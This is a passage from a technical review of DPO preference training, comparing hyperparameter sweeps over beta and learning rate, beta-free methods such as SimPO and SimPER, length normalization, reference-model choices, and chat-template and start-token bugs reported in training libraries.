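*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller sweep on UltraFeedback. It trains each model with three betas and three learning rates and keeps the setting with the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 1.

| Model | Betas tried | Chosen beta | Learning rates tried | Chosen learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
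| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.03 | 3e-8, 1e-7, 3e-7 | 1e-7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | 0.01 | 1e-7, 3e-7, 1e-6 | 3e-7 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.03 | 1e-7, 3e-7, 1e-6 | 3e-7 |

In all three cases, the chosen beta is the lowest one tested. Liao and colleagues, who also trained on UltraFeedback, found the same with Mistral-7B-Base. A beta of 0.01 did relatively well on MT-Bench, while all the other values they tried scored much lower, some below the SFT model.

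Together with the Qwen3 grid, these sweeps suggest that the default beta of 0.1 is often too high for general chat data. The evidence for Qwen3 is indirect because its main grid stopped at 0.08. Only the earlier automatic search went up to 1, and it optimized for validation loss rather than benchmark scores. None of the sweeps shows how low beta should go.

The learning rates are less consistent across the sweeps. On UltraFeedback, the best rate for Qwen3-8B was at least 4e-6, but Im and colleagues chose 3e-7 for a Llama model of the same size, although they also tried 1e-6. The starting models may explain some of this gap. Their Llama and Mistral models were finished chat models, which might need only small changes, whereas the Qwen3 models had only been through supervised fine-tuning. But the rate chosen for OLMo-7B-SFT was also 3e-7, and that model had no preference training either. The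 sweeps also differ in model family and in the benchmark used for selection, so we can't tell from them which difference matters.

### Methods that adapt or remove beta

Several newer methods promise to make this tuning unnecessary. β-DPO gives each pair its own beta,

$$\beta_i = \big[1 + \alpha\,(M_i - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

where $M_i$ is the pair's margin multiplied by the base value $\beta_0$, and $M_0$ is a baseline for it. With $\beta_0$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.6, a pair that lies 0.5 above the baseline gets a beta of 0.13, and one that lies 0.5 below gets 0.07. The method also filters out unusual pairs. A team no longer has to choose one beta for all pairs, but it does have to choose $\beta_0$, $\alpha$ and the strength of the filter.

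ε-DPO chooses for each pair between the current beta and values slightly above and below it. SimPER drops beta and the reference model altogether. It raises the average token probability of the chosen response (the geometric mean) and lowers that of the rejected one. RMiPO, which Liao and colleagues propose, builds on SimPO. SimPO's loss asks for a minimum gap between the two responses, and RMiPO sets this gap for each pair from how strongly the responses depend on the prompt.

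Liao and colleagues compared these methods on four starting models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of combinations in the listed search ranges.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Base | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Base | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% | 3 |
| β-DPO | 15.7% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 43.4% | 24 |
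| ε-DPO | 22.0% | 35.6% | 26.0% | 46.4% | 3 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% | 24 |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% | 1 |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% | 1 |

β-DPO had eight times as many combinations as DPO and still lost to it on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The comparison between DPO and ε-DPO is fairer, since both had three, and ε-DPO won by 6 to 9 percentage points on every model. It is less clear that the adaptive beta deserves the credit. In these runs, one adjustment changes beta by at most 2%, so a gain of this size would require many adjustments that build up over training. The gain also nearly disappears on MT-Bench, where the two methods' scores differ by at most 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

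RMiPO's single combination may still reflect earlier tuning. Its smallest and largest gaps, 0.3 and 1.6, are the ends of the range that Liao and colleagues searched for SimPO, and its beta of 2 also comes from SimPO's range. They acknowledge that RMiPO works only if beta is already within a reasonable range. SimPER has no such values to set, so its results are the best evidence here that a method can work without beta. Liao and colleagues found SimPER's training less stable, but they are promoting a rival method.

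Unequal tuning also affects the comparison between DPO and N-DPO, a method proposed by Im and colleagues. N-DPO adds a penalty to length-normalized DPO that keeps the combined probability of the two responses near its starting value. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points in length-controlled win rate. But the sweep also included five values for the penalty's strength, so N-DPO's best result could come from 45 combinations, compared with nine for DPO. Im and colleagues describe N-DPO as robust to the penalty's strength because the share of correctly ordered pairs hardly changed between strengths of 0.025 and 0.1. However, they searched for the best beta and learning rate again at each strength, so the test doesn't show whether N-DPO is still robust when those two settings are tuned only once.

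Compared methods can differ in training compute as well as in the number of settings tried. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, learn a scale for each prompt, which works like a separate beta within a factor of two of the common one. Fitting it requires first training five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts. Together with the final model, these take about as much compute as five full DPO runs. The version with length normalization won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons with a matched DPO model on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, as scored by a reward model. With the same training compute, a team could have tried five DPO settings and kept the best. The method also uses annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred a response, which DPO ignores, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the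 learned scale.

All these comparisons report the best result for each method. They don't measure sensitivity, which is how far results fall when the settings are wrong. To measure it, researchers would have to train every method on the same grid, with equal numbers of runs, and compare the spread of the scores as well as the maximum. The grid would need to include the learning rate, which still has to be set for all of these methods. In the Dolci runs, the best beta over all benchmarks was 0.01 at every model size, while the best learning rate varied by a factor of 20, so a method that only adapts beta would have left most of the tuning still to do.

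## Experiments on length normalization and the reference model in DPO

Besides tuning beta and the learning rate, teams can change how the DPO loss treats response length, and they can replace, update or remove the reference model. These choices interact because comparing the model with a reference cancels part of the effect of length, so a method without a reference must handle length another way.

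### How DPO makes responses longer

A small length difference in the preference data can turn into a large one in the trained model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. But the trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and responses were longer at lower values of beta.

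A plausible explanation is that the DPO loss lowers the probability of an early EOS token when the rejected response is the shorter one. A small change in this probability can have a large effect on length because the response can end at many points. If the model ends its response after any given sentence with a probability of 0.2, it writes five sentences on average, and halving that probability raises the average to ten.

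Measurements on a larger model fit this explanation. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports token probabilities before and after DPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral SFT model on UltraFeedback. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, DPO lowered the probability of EOS the most. A smaller beta lowered it further and generally led to longer outputs. With the best beta, the average output was 75% longer than the SFT model's.

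DPO doesn't always lengthen responses, though. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own responses, and its average answer on AlpacaEval 2 went from 1,899 characters to 1,837. The model had already been tuned for chat, and a separate scoring model had picked the better response in each pair, so either the starting model or the data could explain why the responses didn't get longer.

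### Adding a length penalty to DPO

Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeat DPO's derivation. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta D + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

where $D$ is the usual margin and $|y|$ the number of tokens in a response. When the chosen response is longer, the new term lowers the loss as if the model had already learned part of the preference. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts training with 0.27 in the logistic factor of its gradient. A pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. Without the penalty, both would start at 0.5.

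In the ideal solution, each additional token lowers a response's log-probability by $\alpha/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the effect of the same penalty. A value of $\alpha$ is therefore hard to interpret without its $\beta$. The paper is also unclear about the value of $\alpha$ for the summaries, since one passage gives 0.05 and another lists 0.2 and 0.5. If the chosen summary is ten tokens longer than the rejected one, the predicted probability that it wins at the start of training is 0.62 with an $\alpha$ of 0.05 and 0.99 with an $\alpha$ of 0.5.

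GPT-4 compared 256 responses per setting with the chosen responses in the data. At the same beta, the length penalty shortened responses without a statistically significant change in win rate. Models trained with the penalty and a small beta wrote responses about as long as those from models trained without the penalty at a beta of 0.5, but the penalized models' win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The small beta let the model move further from the reference model, while the penalty kept its responses from getting longer.

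The penalty also changed the course of training. In an ordinary DPO run on HH-RLHF, responses nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. The penalized run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, less than 40% of the KL divergence, and almost half the length. A team that saw only the ordinary run might have concluded that DPO could learn nothing more from the data after a few hundred steps.

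Meng and colleagues later tested the same penalty on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with DPO, it changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by +2.3, +0.5, −0.6 and +0.8 percentage points. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) lists standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 points for most scores of this kind, so only the first change is clearly larger than the noise. The evidence for the large gain at equal length therefore comes from one 2.8-billion-parameter model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood and reports better performance with outputs 10 to 40% shorter.

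Park and colleagues trace the growth in length to the implicit reward, beta times the log-ratio. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own responses. They interpret this as a bias that appears outside the training data, similar to the way PPO can exploit a reward model.

However, part of that correlation would appear even if the model had no bias towards length. When a model samples its own text, the expected log-ratio of each token is never negative, because it is the KL divergence at that position. If it averages 0.1 per token, a 100-token response has a log-ratio of about 10 and a 200-token response about 20, so longer samples tend to have higher implicit rewards. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for the cause of the doubled length, although the doubling itself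 is not in doubt.

### SimPO and its ablations

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues propose, removes the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response should lead. In the pair from the first section, the chosen response had 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60, and the rejected one had 25 tokens and a log-probability of −45. The chosen response is 15 behind when log-probabilities are summed, but 0.3 ahead when they are averaged per token, at −1.5 against −1.8. With a beta of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1, SimPO's target lead is $\gamma$ divided by beta, or 0.5. The current lead is below that target, and the loss starts at 0.91.

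Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a Base and an Instruct version. For the Base versions, they trained an SFT model on the UltraChat dialogues and then used the UltraFeedback pairs for preference training. For the Instruct versions, they took finished chat models, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and kept the best and worst according to a small scoring model. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than DPO's in all four cases, by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

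These four cases provide less independent evidence than they may seem to. The win rates for DPO and SimPO in Liao and colleagues' comparison of beta-free methods match these to the decimal, so that comparison almost certainly reuses the same results rather than replicating them. Meng and colleagues write that they tuned every method thoroughly, but if the search ranges listed in Liao and colleagues' comparison describe the original search, SimPO had eight times as many chances as DPO to produce a good result.

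An ablation on the Mistral models removed one part of SimPO at a time. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
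| SimPO without target margin | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |

Without length normalization, the model wrote long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO on three of the four measures. This happened because, as the example pair shows, a longer response usually has a lower summed log-probability. When the chosen response is longer, a loss computed on sums has to raise its probability a great deal before its sum exceeds that of the rejected response.

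Removing the target margin also reduced SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 4.7 of 6.4 points on the Base model but only 1.2 of 5.3 points on the Instruct model. Length normalization without a reference model was evidently not enough by itself to outperform DPO. RRHF and ORPO, two earlier methods that also use length-normalized probabilities and no reference model, had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in all four cases. Unlike SimPO, however, both also train directly on the chosen responses.

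The evaluation metric also affects the ranking. Models trained with CPO, a reference-free method that sums log-probabilities, produced responses about 50% longer than SimPO's. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard, which doesn't penalize length (22.6% vs. 21.0%), but lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (23.8% vs. 32.1%). On MT-Bench, DPO and SimPO scores differed by at most 0.3 on a ten-point scale.

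Length normalization doesn't keep output length constant either. In another experiment, SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, and the model's average answer became 17% longer.

### Separating normalization from beta

SimPO's recommended beta of 2 to 2.5, once divided by response length, is much lower than DPO's default of 0.1. Switching from one loss to the other therefore also changes the effective beta, and the improvement could come from either change.

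Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a smaller beta without length normalization. They trained for three epochs on UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. On the Mistral SFT model, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.0% to 16.3%. On the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, the best beta was 0.02, which gave a win rate of 10.5%, compared with 9.4% at 0.1. A beta of 0.02 was also best for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

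All three models in these sweeps did better with a beta well below 0.1, but the safe lower limit differed between them. Tulu 2 performed worse than its SFT model at 0.01 and produced degenerate text at 0.005, while the Qwen2 model degenerated at 0.001.

The tuned DPO model's 16.3% is close to the 16.8% that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO without its target margin. Both teams used a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback. The comparison is rough because the SFT models weren't identical, but it suggests that length normalization has no large effect beyond what a lower beta provides.

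Removing length normalization makes the same beta act far more strongly, so the poor result in that ablation might simply reflect a bad beta. Liu and colleagues' experiments make this unlikely. They tuned beta for the same loss without a target margin, found the best value at 100, and still got only 12.8%, with outputs more than twice as long as those from tuned DPO. A reference-free loss on summed log-probabilities thus did badly in two studies, including one that tuned beta, although both used Mistral models and UltraFeedback.

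Im and colleagues don't separate the effects in DPO itself, because their N-DPO adds length normalization and a penalty together. With $\bar\pi$ for a response's average token probability (the geometric mean), the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here, dividing by length serves the separate purpose of making the two responses' probabilities comparable. In the example pair, the full probabilities are $e^{-60}$ and $e^{-45}$, so their sum would depend almost entirely on the shorter response. With the division, the values are 0.22 and 0.17.

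The penalty targets large drops in the log-probability of individual tokens, which length normalization can't limit because it scales all tokens in a response equally. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed most token log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. N-DPO reduced these extreme drops and left most other tokens nearly unchanged, and the penalty probably accounts for most of this effect. Liu and colleagues also found that a few tokens changed far more than the rest on Mistral-7B, so the pattern isn't specific to one model family.

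To isolate the effect of length normalization, researchers would have to train DPO with and without it, cover the same range of effective betas in both cases, and keep the target margin, the penalty and the reference model the same. Otherwise, a higher score for the length-normalized version doesn't show that a team should add length normalization to an already tuned DPO recipe.

### What the reference model contributes

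Meng and colleagues write that DPO's reward "implicitly facilitates length normalization". The original DPO loss doesn't divide by length, but it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes most of the penalty a response gets for being long. Long and short responses therefore both start with a log-ratio of 0.

Their measurements show that this only partly works. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-likelihood was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which is close to the SFT model's value.

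Liu and colleagues tried a stranger reference, the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt. It can't judge whether a response answers the question, but it still accounts for how improbable a long text is. On the Mistral model, it gave the following results, with output length relative to the SFT model's:

| Training | Best beta | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Output length |
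|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 7.6% | 1.0 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.3% | 1.8 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.6% | 1.9 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.8% | 3.6 |

A reference model without access to the prompt still prevented most of the extra growth in length. Giving it the prompt added 2.7 points to the win rate. These results cover only one model, with one reported result per method, but they suggest that the reference model both limits length and uses the prompt to improve the win rate, and that length normalization can replace only the first effect.

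The case for removing the reference model is that DPO's training objective doesn't match how the model is used. DPO can rank a pair correctly by its log-ratios while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also points out in its account of SimPO. Meng and colleagues found this in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, and they suspect that it makes DPO's results worse.

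Liu and colleagues' figures are evidence against this explanation, because ranking given responses better did not lead to better generated ones. With beta at 0.01, the model gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.5% of validation pairs and had a win rate of 16.3%. Lowering beta to 0.005 raised the share to 70.4% but reduced the win rate to 12.4%. The reference-free loss reached 69.7% with a win rate of 12.8%.

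Removing the reference model saves time and memory. In the Llama-3-8B runs, SimPO used about 20% less time and 10% less memory per GPU than an ordinary DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference model separately from training.

Whether reference-free methods outperform DPO depends on the DPO model they are compared with. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO's Mistral model scored 14.7%, while Zephyr, a well-known DPO model trained with a beta of 0.1, scored 13.4%. Liu and colleagues trained a DPO model with a beta of 0.01 that scored higher than both.

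### A reference other than the starting model

Normally, the model in training starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at 0. With a different reference, the starting margin is

$$D_0 = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

In the example pair, the starting model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected response −45, so the chosen response is 15 behind. If a stronger reference model gives −55 and −50, it puts the chosen response only 5 behind, and the margin starts at −10. Training then has to raise the margin to zero before the loss on the pair falls to 0.693, which is where it would start if the starting model were the reference. If the reference put the chosen response 20 behind instead, the margin would start at +5 and the pair would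 get less weight from the first step.

A different reference model thus changes which pairs matter and what beta does. With a beta of 1, a pair with a margin of −10 gets nearly the maximum weight, but the weight falls quickly once the model ranks the two responses as the reference does. A large beta therefore keeps the trained model's preferences close to the reference's, which makes sense if the reference is better than the starting model.

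Liu and colleagues trained their two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with two stronger reference models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Beta | Mistral, own reference | Mistral, Mistral v0.2 | Mistral, Llama 3 | Tulu 2, own reference | Tulu 2, Mistral v0.2 | Tulu 2, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
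| 10 | – | 18.7 | 13.3 | – | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 1 | – | 20.3 | 9.6 | – | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 9.4 | degenerate | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 7.9 | degenerate | 9.2 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 11.7 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.3 |

The Mistral model improved by 4 points when Mistral v0.2 was its reference, and the best beta rose from 0.01 to 1. But Mistral v0.2 scores 20.6% on its own, about the same as the model trained with it. A team that already has such a reference model could use it instead of training another, unless the team needs its own model for other reasons.

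For Tulu 2, the best result with a stronger reference was 0.7 points above the best with its own reference, which is within the noise. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 scored below its SFT score of 8.5% at high betas, and training failed at the other betas. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference must be similar to the model being trained. Mistral v0.2 comes from the same base model as their Mistral SFT model, whereas Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2.

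The evidence for this rule is thin. It comes from only four combinations, and Llama 2 7B is not obviously closer to Llama 3 70B than to Mistral-7B. The two Llama generations use different tokenizers. The experiments do show that a much stronger reference can make training worse, and that a beta tuned for one reference can be a hundred times too small for another.

They also used the best DPO model as the reference for a new run from the same SFT model, but this brought no clear gain. The new model scored 16.8% at a beta of 1, compared with 16.2% for the reference model, and scored lower at every other beta.

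### Updating the reference during training

A team can also start with the usual reference and let it follow the model in training. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested two versions of this idea, which they call TR-DPO. The soft update mixes the weights after every step,

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current model's weights and $\alpha$ is now a mixing factor. The hard update copies the current model into the reference every $\tau$ steps. This is close to classical PPO, where, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes, the reference is typically the previous version of the model and not the SFT model.

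Experiments on Pythia models compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO, using a beta of 0.05, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 and a $\tau$ of 512. GPT-4 judged 500 responses per comparison. The table shows how often TR-DPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Model | Update | HH-RLHF, won / lost | Reddit summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | soft | 42.4% / 32.4% | 46.4% / 41.8% |
| 2.8B | hard | 39.8% / 36.8% | 47.4% / 42.0% |
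| 6.9B | soft | 35.0% / 40.6% | 40.0% / 47.8% |
| 6.9B | hard | 39.6% / 37.4% | 49.4% / 41.0% |
| 12B | soft | 40.0% / 36.0% | 43.8% / 45.0% |
| 12B | hard | 39.4% / 34.2% | 42.0% / 45.6% |

TR-DPO lost four of the twelve comparisons. The paper reports that the 2.8-billion-parameter results pass Fisher's exact test. But by a simple sign test that ignores ties, only the first dialogue result clearly exceeds chance. The hard update's 8.4-point win on summaries at 6.9 billion parameters, which the paper highlights in its introduction, is borderline. The soft update lost by 7.8 points on the same model and data.

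The results on Llama-3-8B look much stronger. On the Base version, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. On the Instruct version, it rose from 40.3% to 43.5% and 42.8%. But Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues and trained only the new models. Their Base SFT model scored 8.5% before preference training, while the SFT model used for the DPO score had scored 6.2%. For the Instruct version, they chose each pair from eight sampled responses instead of five, which tends to widen the gap between the best and worst responses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the starting model and the data.

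Updating the reference model might only loosen the constraint, as with the moving-average reference in PPO, and a lower beta would do that too. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia with DPO and TR-DPO at several betas. GPT-4 rated the two methods similarly at low KL divergence. At higher KL divergence, ordinary DPO's ratings fell, while TR-DPO's held up and reached a higher peak. This is the best evidence that updating does something a lower beta can't, but the ratings cover only one small model's responses to 150 provocative prompts.

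With the soft update at an $\alpha$ of 0.8, the value used on Llama 3, the reference stays less than one step behind the model. Margins therefore remain near 0, and every pair keeps about the same weight however well the model has learned the preference. Beta then does little more than scale the gradient by a constant factor, which AdamW largely cancels. When Rafailov and colleagues deliberately removed the weighting of pairs by margin from DPO, their summarization model degenerated. It is unclear why the Llama models didn't, though a lower learning rate or shorter training could explain it. A run with a fixed weight for every pair and no reference model would show whether the moving reference still contributes anything.

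Updating the reference model less often keeps more of DPO's usual behaviour, because pairs can lose weight between updates. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) applies this to models that process images. It trains on easy, then medium, then hard pairs, and makes the current model the new reference after each stage. Each new reference resets the limit on drift, so the final model can be much further from the SFT model than any single stage would allow.

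### Cached reference probabilities

If the reference model is fixed, a team can compute its log-probabilities once, store two numbers per pair, and free the model's memory before training starts. Meng and colleagues mention this separation. The stored numbers are valid only as long as the text, chat template, tokenizer and reference model stay the same, so a team that updates the reference model during training has to recompute them after every update.

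A mismatch acts like an unintended length penalty or bonus. Suppose the team computed the stored values with the wrong chat template, which lowered the log-probability of every response token by 0.02. A pair with 500 chosen and 300 rejected tokens then starts with a margin of +4 instead of 0. With beta at 0.1, this has the same effect as Park and colleagues' penalty with an $\alpha$ of 0.002. If the error raises the stored log-probabilities instead, the loss favours longer responses. A real template error would affect some tokens more than others, which would add noise to the length effect.

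The reference model can use a different tokenizer from the model being trained. Tulu 2 trained successfully with a Llama 3 reference because DPO needs only one log-probability for each whole response, and each model can compute it with its own tokens. Errors arise when an implementation feeds one model's token IDs to the other or compares the two models token by token. Length-normalized DPO must also use the same token count for both models, since otherwise the two averages are in different units.

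Rounding can matter more when log-probabilities are stored than when they are computed. A 500-token response could plausibly have a summed log-probability near −600, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are 4 apart, so storing the sum in BF16 can shift it by up to 2. In 32-bit format the error is negligible. Rounding errors from the forward pass are mostly random and partly cancel over a response, but the error in a stored value is the same in every epoch.

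When the reference is the starting model, checking that every margin is close to 0 before the first update, with dropout off, catches most of these errors. The average loss is a less sensitive check than the largest margin in the batch. If half the pairs start with a margin of +4 and half with −4, the loss at a beta of 0.1 is 0.713 instead of 0.693, which is easy to overlook in a training log.

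## Bug reports on chat templates, end tokens and loss masks

Checking that every margin starts near 0 finds errors that affect only the policy or only the reference model. If the trainer feeds both models the same wrongly formatted text, their log-probabilities still agree and the check passes. Most faults in chat templates and loss masks affect both models in this way. We know about them mainly from bug reports, forum threads and library documentation, which often explain the cause well but rarely measure how much the fault harms training.

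### One conversation as tokens

In the following example, a user writes "Hi" and the model answers "Hello!". The example uses the Llama 3 format, and a mask value of 1 means the position counts in the loss.

| Position | Token | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start token | 0 |
| 2–5 | User header: opening marker, "user", closing marker, line break | 0 |
| 6 | "Hi" | 0 |
| 7 | End-of-turn token | 0 |
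| 8–11 | Assistant header: opening marker, "assistant", closing marker, line break | 0 |
| 12–13 | "Hello" and "!" | 1 |
| 14 | End-of-turn token | 1 |
| 15–16 | Padding | 0 |

The end-of-turn token acts as the EOS token, and the padding makes the sequence as long as the others in its batch. Only 3 of the 16 positions count toward the loss. When someone uses the finished model, the software supplies positions 1 to 11, and the model continues until it produces the end-of-turn token. Each marker is a single token in the vocabulary. According to PyTorch's documentation, the additional special tokens are untrained in the Llama 3 base model, so the model learns their meaning entirely in later training.

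### Missing and incomplete templates

Without the template, the example contains little more than "Hi" and "Hello!". Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer plain text, but users' messages reach it surrounded by markers that were absent from this training. In DPO, the model learns the preference without the template, although users' prompts always have it. Some of that preference probably carries over to templated prompts because the words are the same, but the training loss doesn't measure how much.

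On 23 February 2024, a user called AlexiaJM reported a bug in the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's public collection of training scripts. In the report's title, AlexiaJM called the bug major and wrote that the SFT and DPO scripts don't apply the chat template. The report was still open in June 2024. A copy of the code from November 2024, Hugging Face's *huggingface alignment handbook*, includes a function for applying the template, but this doesn't show whether the scripts used it correctly in February. Neither fact establishes that the maintainers confirmed the bug, and the report's title alone is weak evidence that models trained with the handbook were damaged.

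Hugging Face's TRL library now applies the chat template automatically when the data consist of messages with marked roles, according to its documentation pages *DPO Trainer* and *SFT Trainer*. Both trainers also accept plain strings, but the DPO documentation doesn't describe applying a template to them. A team that stores its preference pairs as plain strings could therefore still train a chat model without a template.

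Part of the text can go missing even when the trainer applies the template. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how this happened with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model. The developers passed system prompts, such as an instruction to act as a vampire technologist, to the template through a separate argument. A bug in their data processing left this argument empty in every training sample, so the template inserted a default system prompt instead. The trained model did not adopt the personas they gave it and tended to change character mid-conversation.

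About 64% of the examples in the developers' baseline data came from two sets built around system prompts, so the bug affected much of the training. The developers noticed it only when they tried to make the model talk like a pirate. The benchmark scores had looked fine before the fix and didn't change after it.

The SmolLM3 developers also found that a template can suit inference but not training. Qwen3's template drops the model's reasoning from every turn except the last, which saves space in long conversations. The SmolLM3 developers considered it important to keep the reasoning in all turns for training, so they wrote their own template. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now describes a function that returns a training version of a template when the original needs changes. One requirement is that adding a later message leaves earlier text unchanged.

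The Transformers library used to supply a default chat template for models that had none. According to a forum answer in *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*, this led to various issues, and users now have to add a template themselves. A missing template therefore causes an error, which is much easier to notice than a wrong format.

Library updates can also change how the same text is tokenized. *New Model additions*, the March 2026 release notes for Transformers, reports that one family of tokenizers had lost a character-normalization table between versions 4 and 5. The maintainers found this by comparing the two versions in a regression test. Reference probabilities cached under version 4 would be out of date for text whose tokens changed.

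### Doubled start tokens

The Llama 3 template already contains the start token. If a program converts the conversation to text and then runs a tokenizer set to add its own, the sequence begins with two start tokens. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr shows code that does this and reports that TRL's SFT trainer used the same tokenizer setting. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that duplicated special tokens hurt performance and recommends switching the setting off or converting the conversation to tokens in one step.

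Users can disagree about whether the fault exists because they use different routes. In *two BOS token id is right?*, hpsun reported that a Llama 3.1 prompt began with the start token's ID, 128000, twice. Someone replied that they couldn't reproduce this and posted code that used the one-step route.

A model trained this way learns to answer after two start tokens. If the software that runs it supplies only one, every prompt differs slightly from the training data. In DPO, the extra token comes before both responses and is in the input to both the policy and the reference model, so the margins still start at 0. Daniel Han, a developer of the training library Unsloth, said in a talk that such a model can train successfully and then lose accuracy in use. AI Engineer's summary of the talk, *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (2024), gives no figure for the drop.

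A correctly trained model can also receive a doubled start token when it is run. *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* fixed this in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models. llama.cpp had failed to remove the duplicate when its input settings disagreed with the template's. Papers seldom specify how the start token was handled, but the appendix of *Dropping the Anchor* (2026) includes the Llama 3 template and a warning not to add the token a second time.

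The only measured effect in these reports concerns a missing start token. RLHFlow, a group that publishes open reward models, trained a Llama 3 SFT model without one because the official tokenizer changed after the project. The group told ZhaofengWu in *Missing BOS token in tokenized text* that the effect on reward-model accuracy was less than 1%, but didn't describe the comparison behind this number. It also removed the start token when running its reward model, so the format matched the one used in training. The figure may not apply to models trained with one format and used with another.

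### End tokens mistaken for padding

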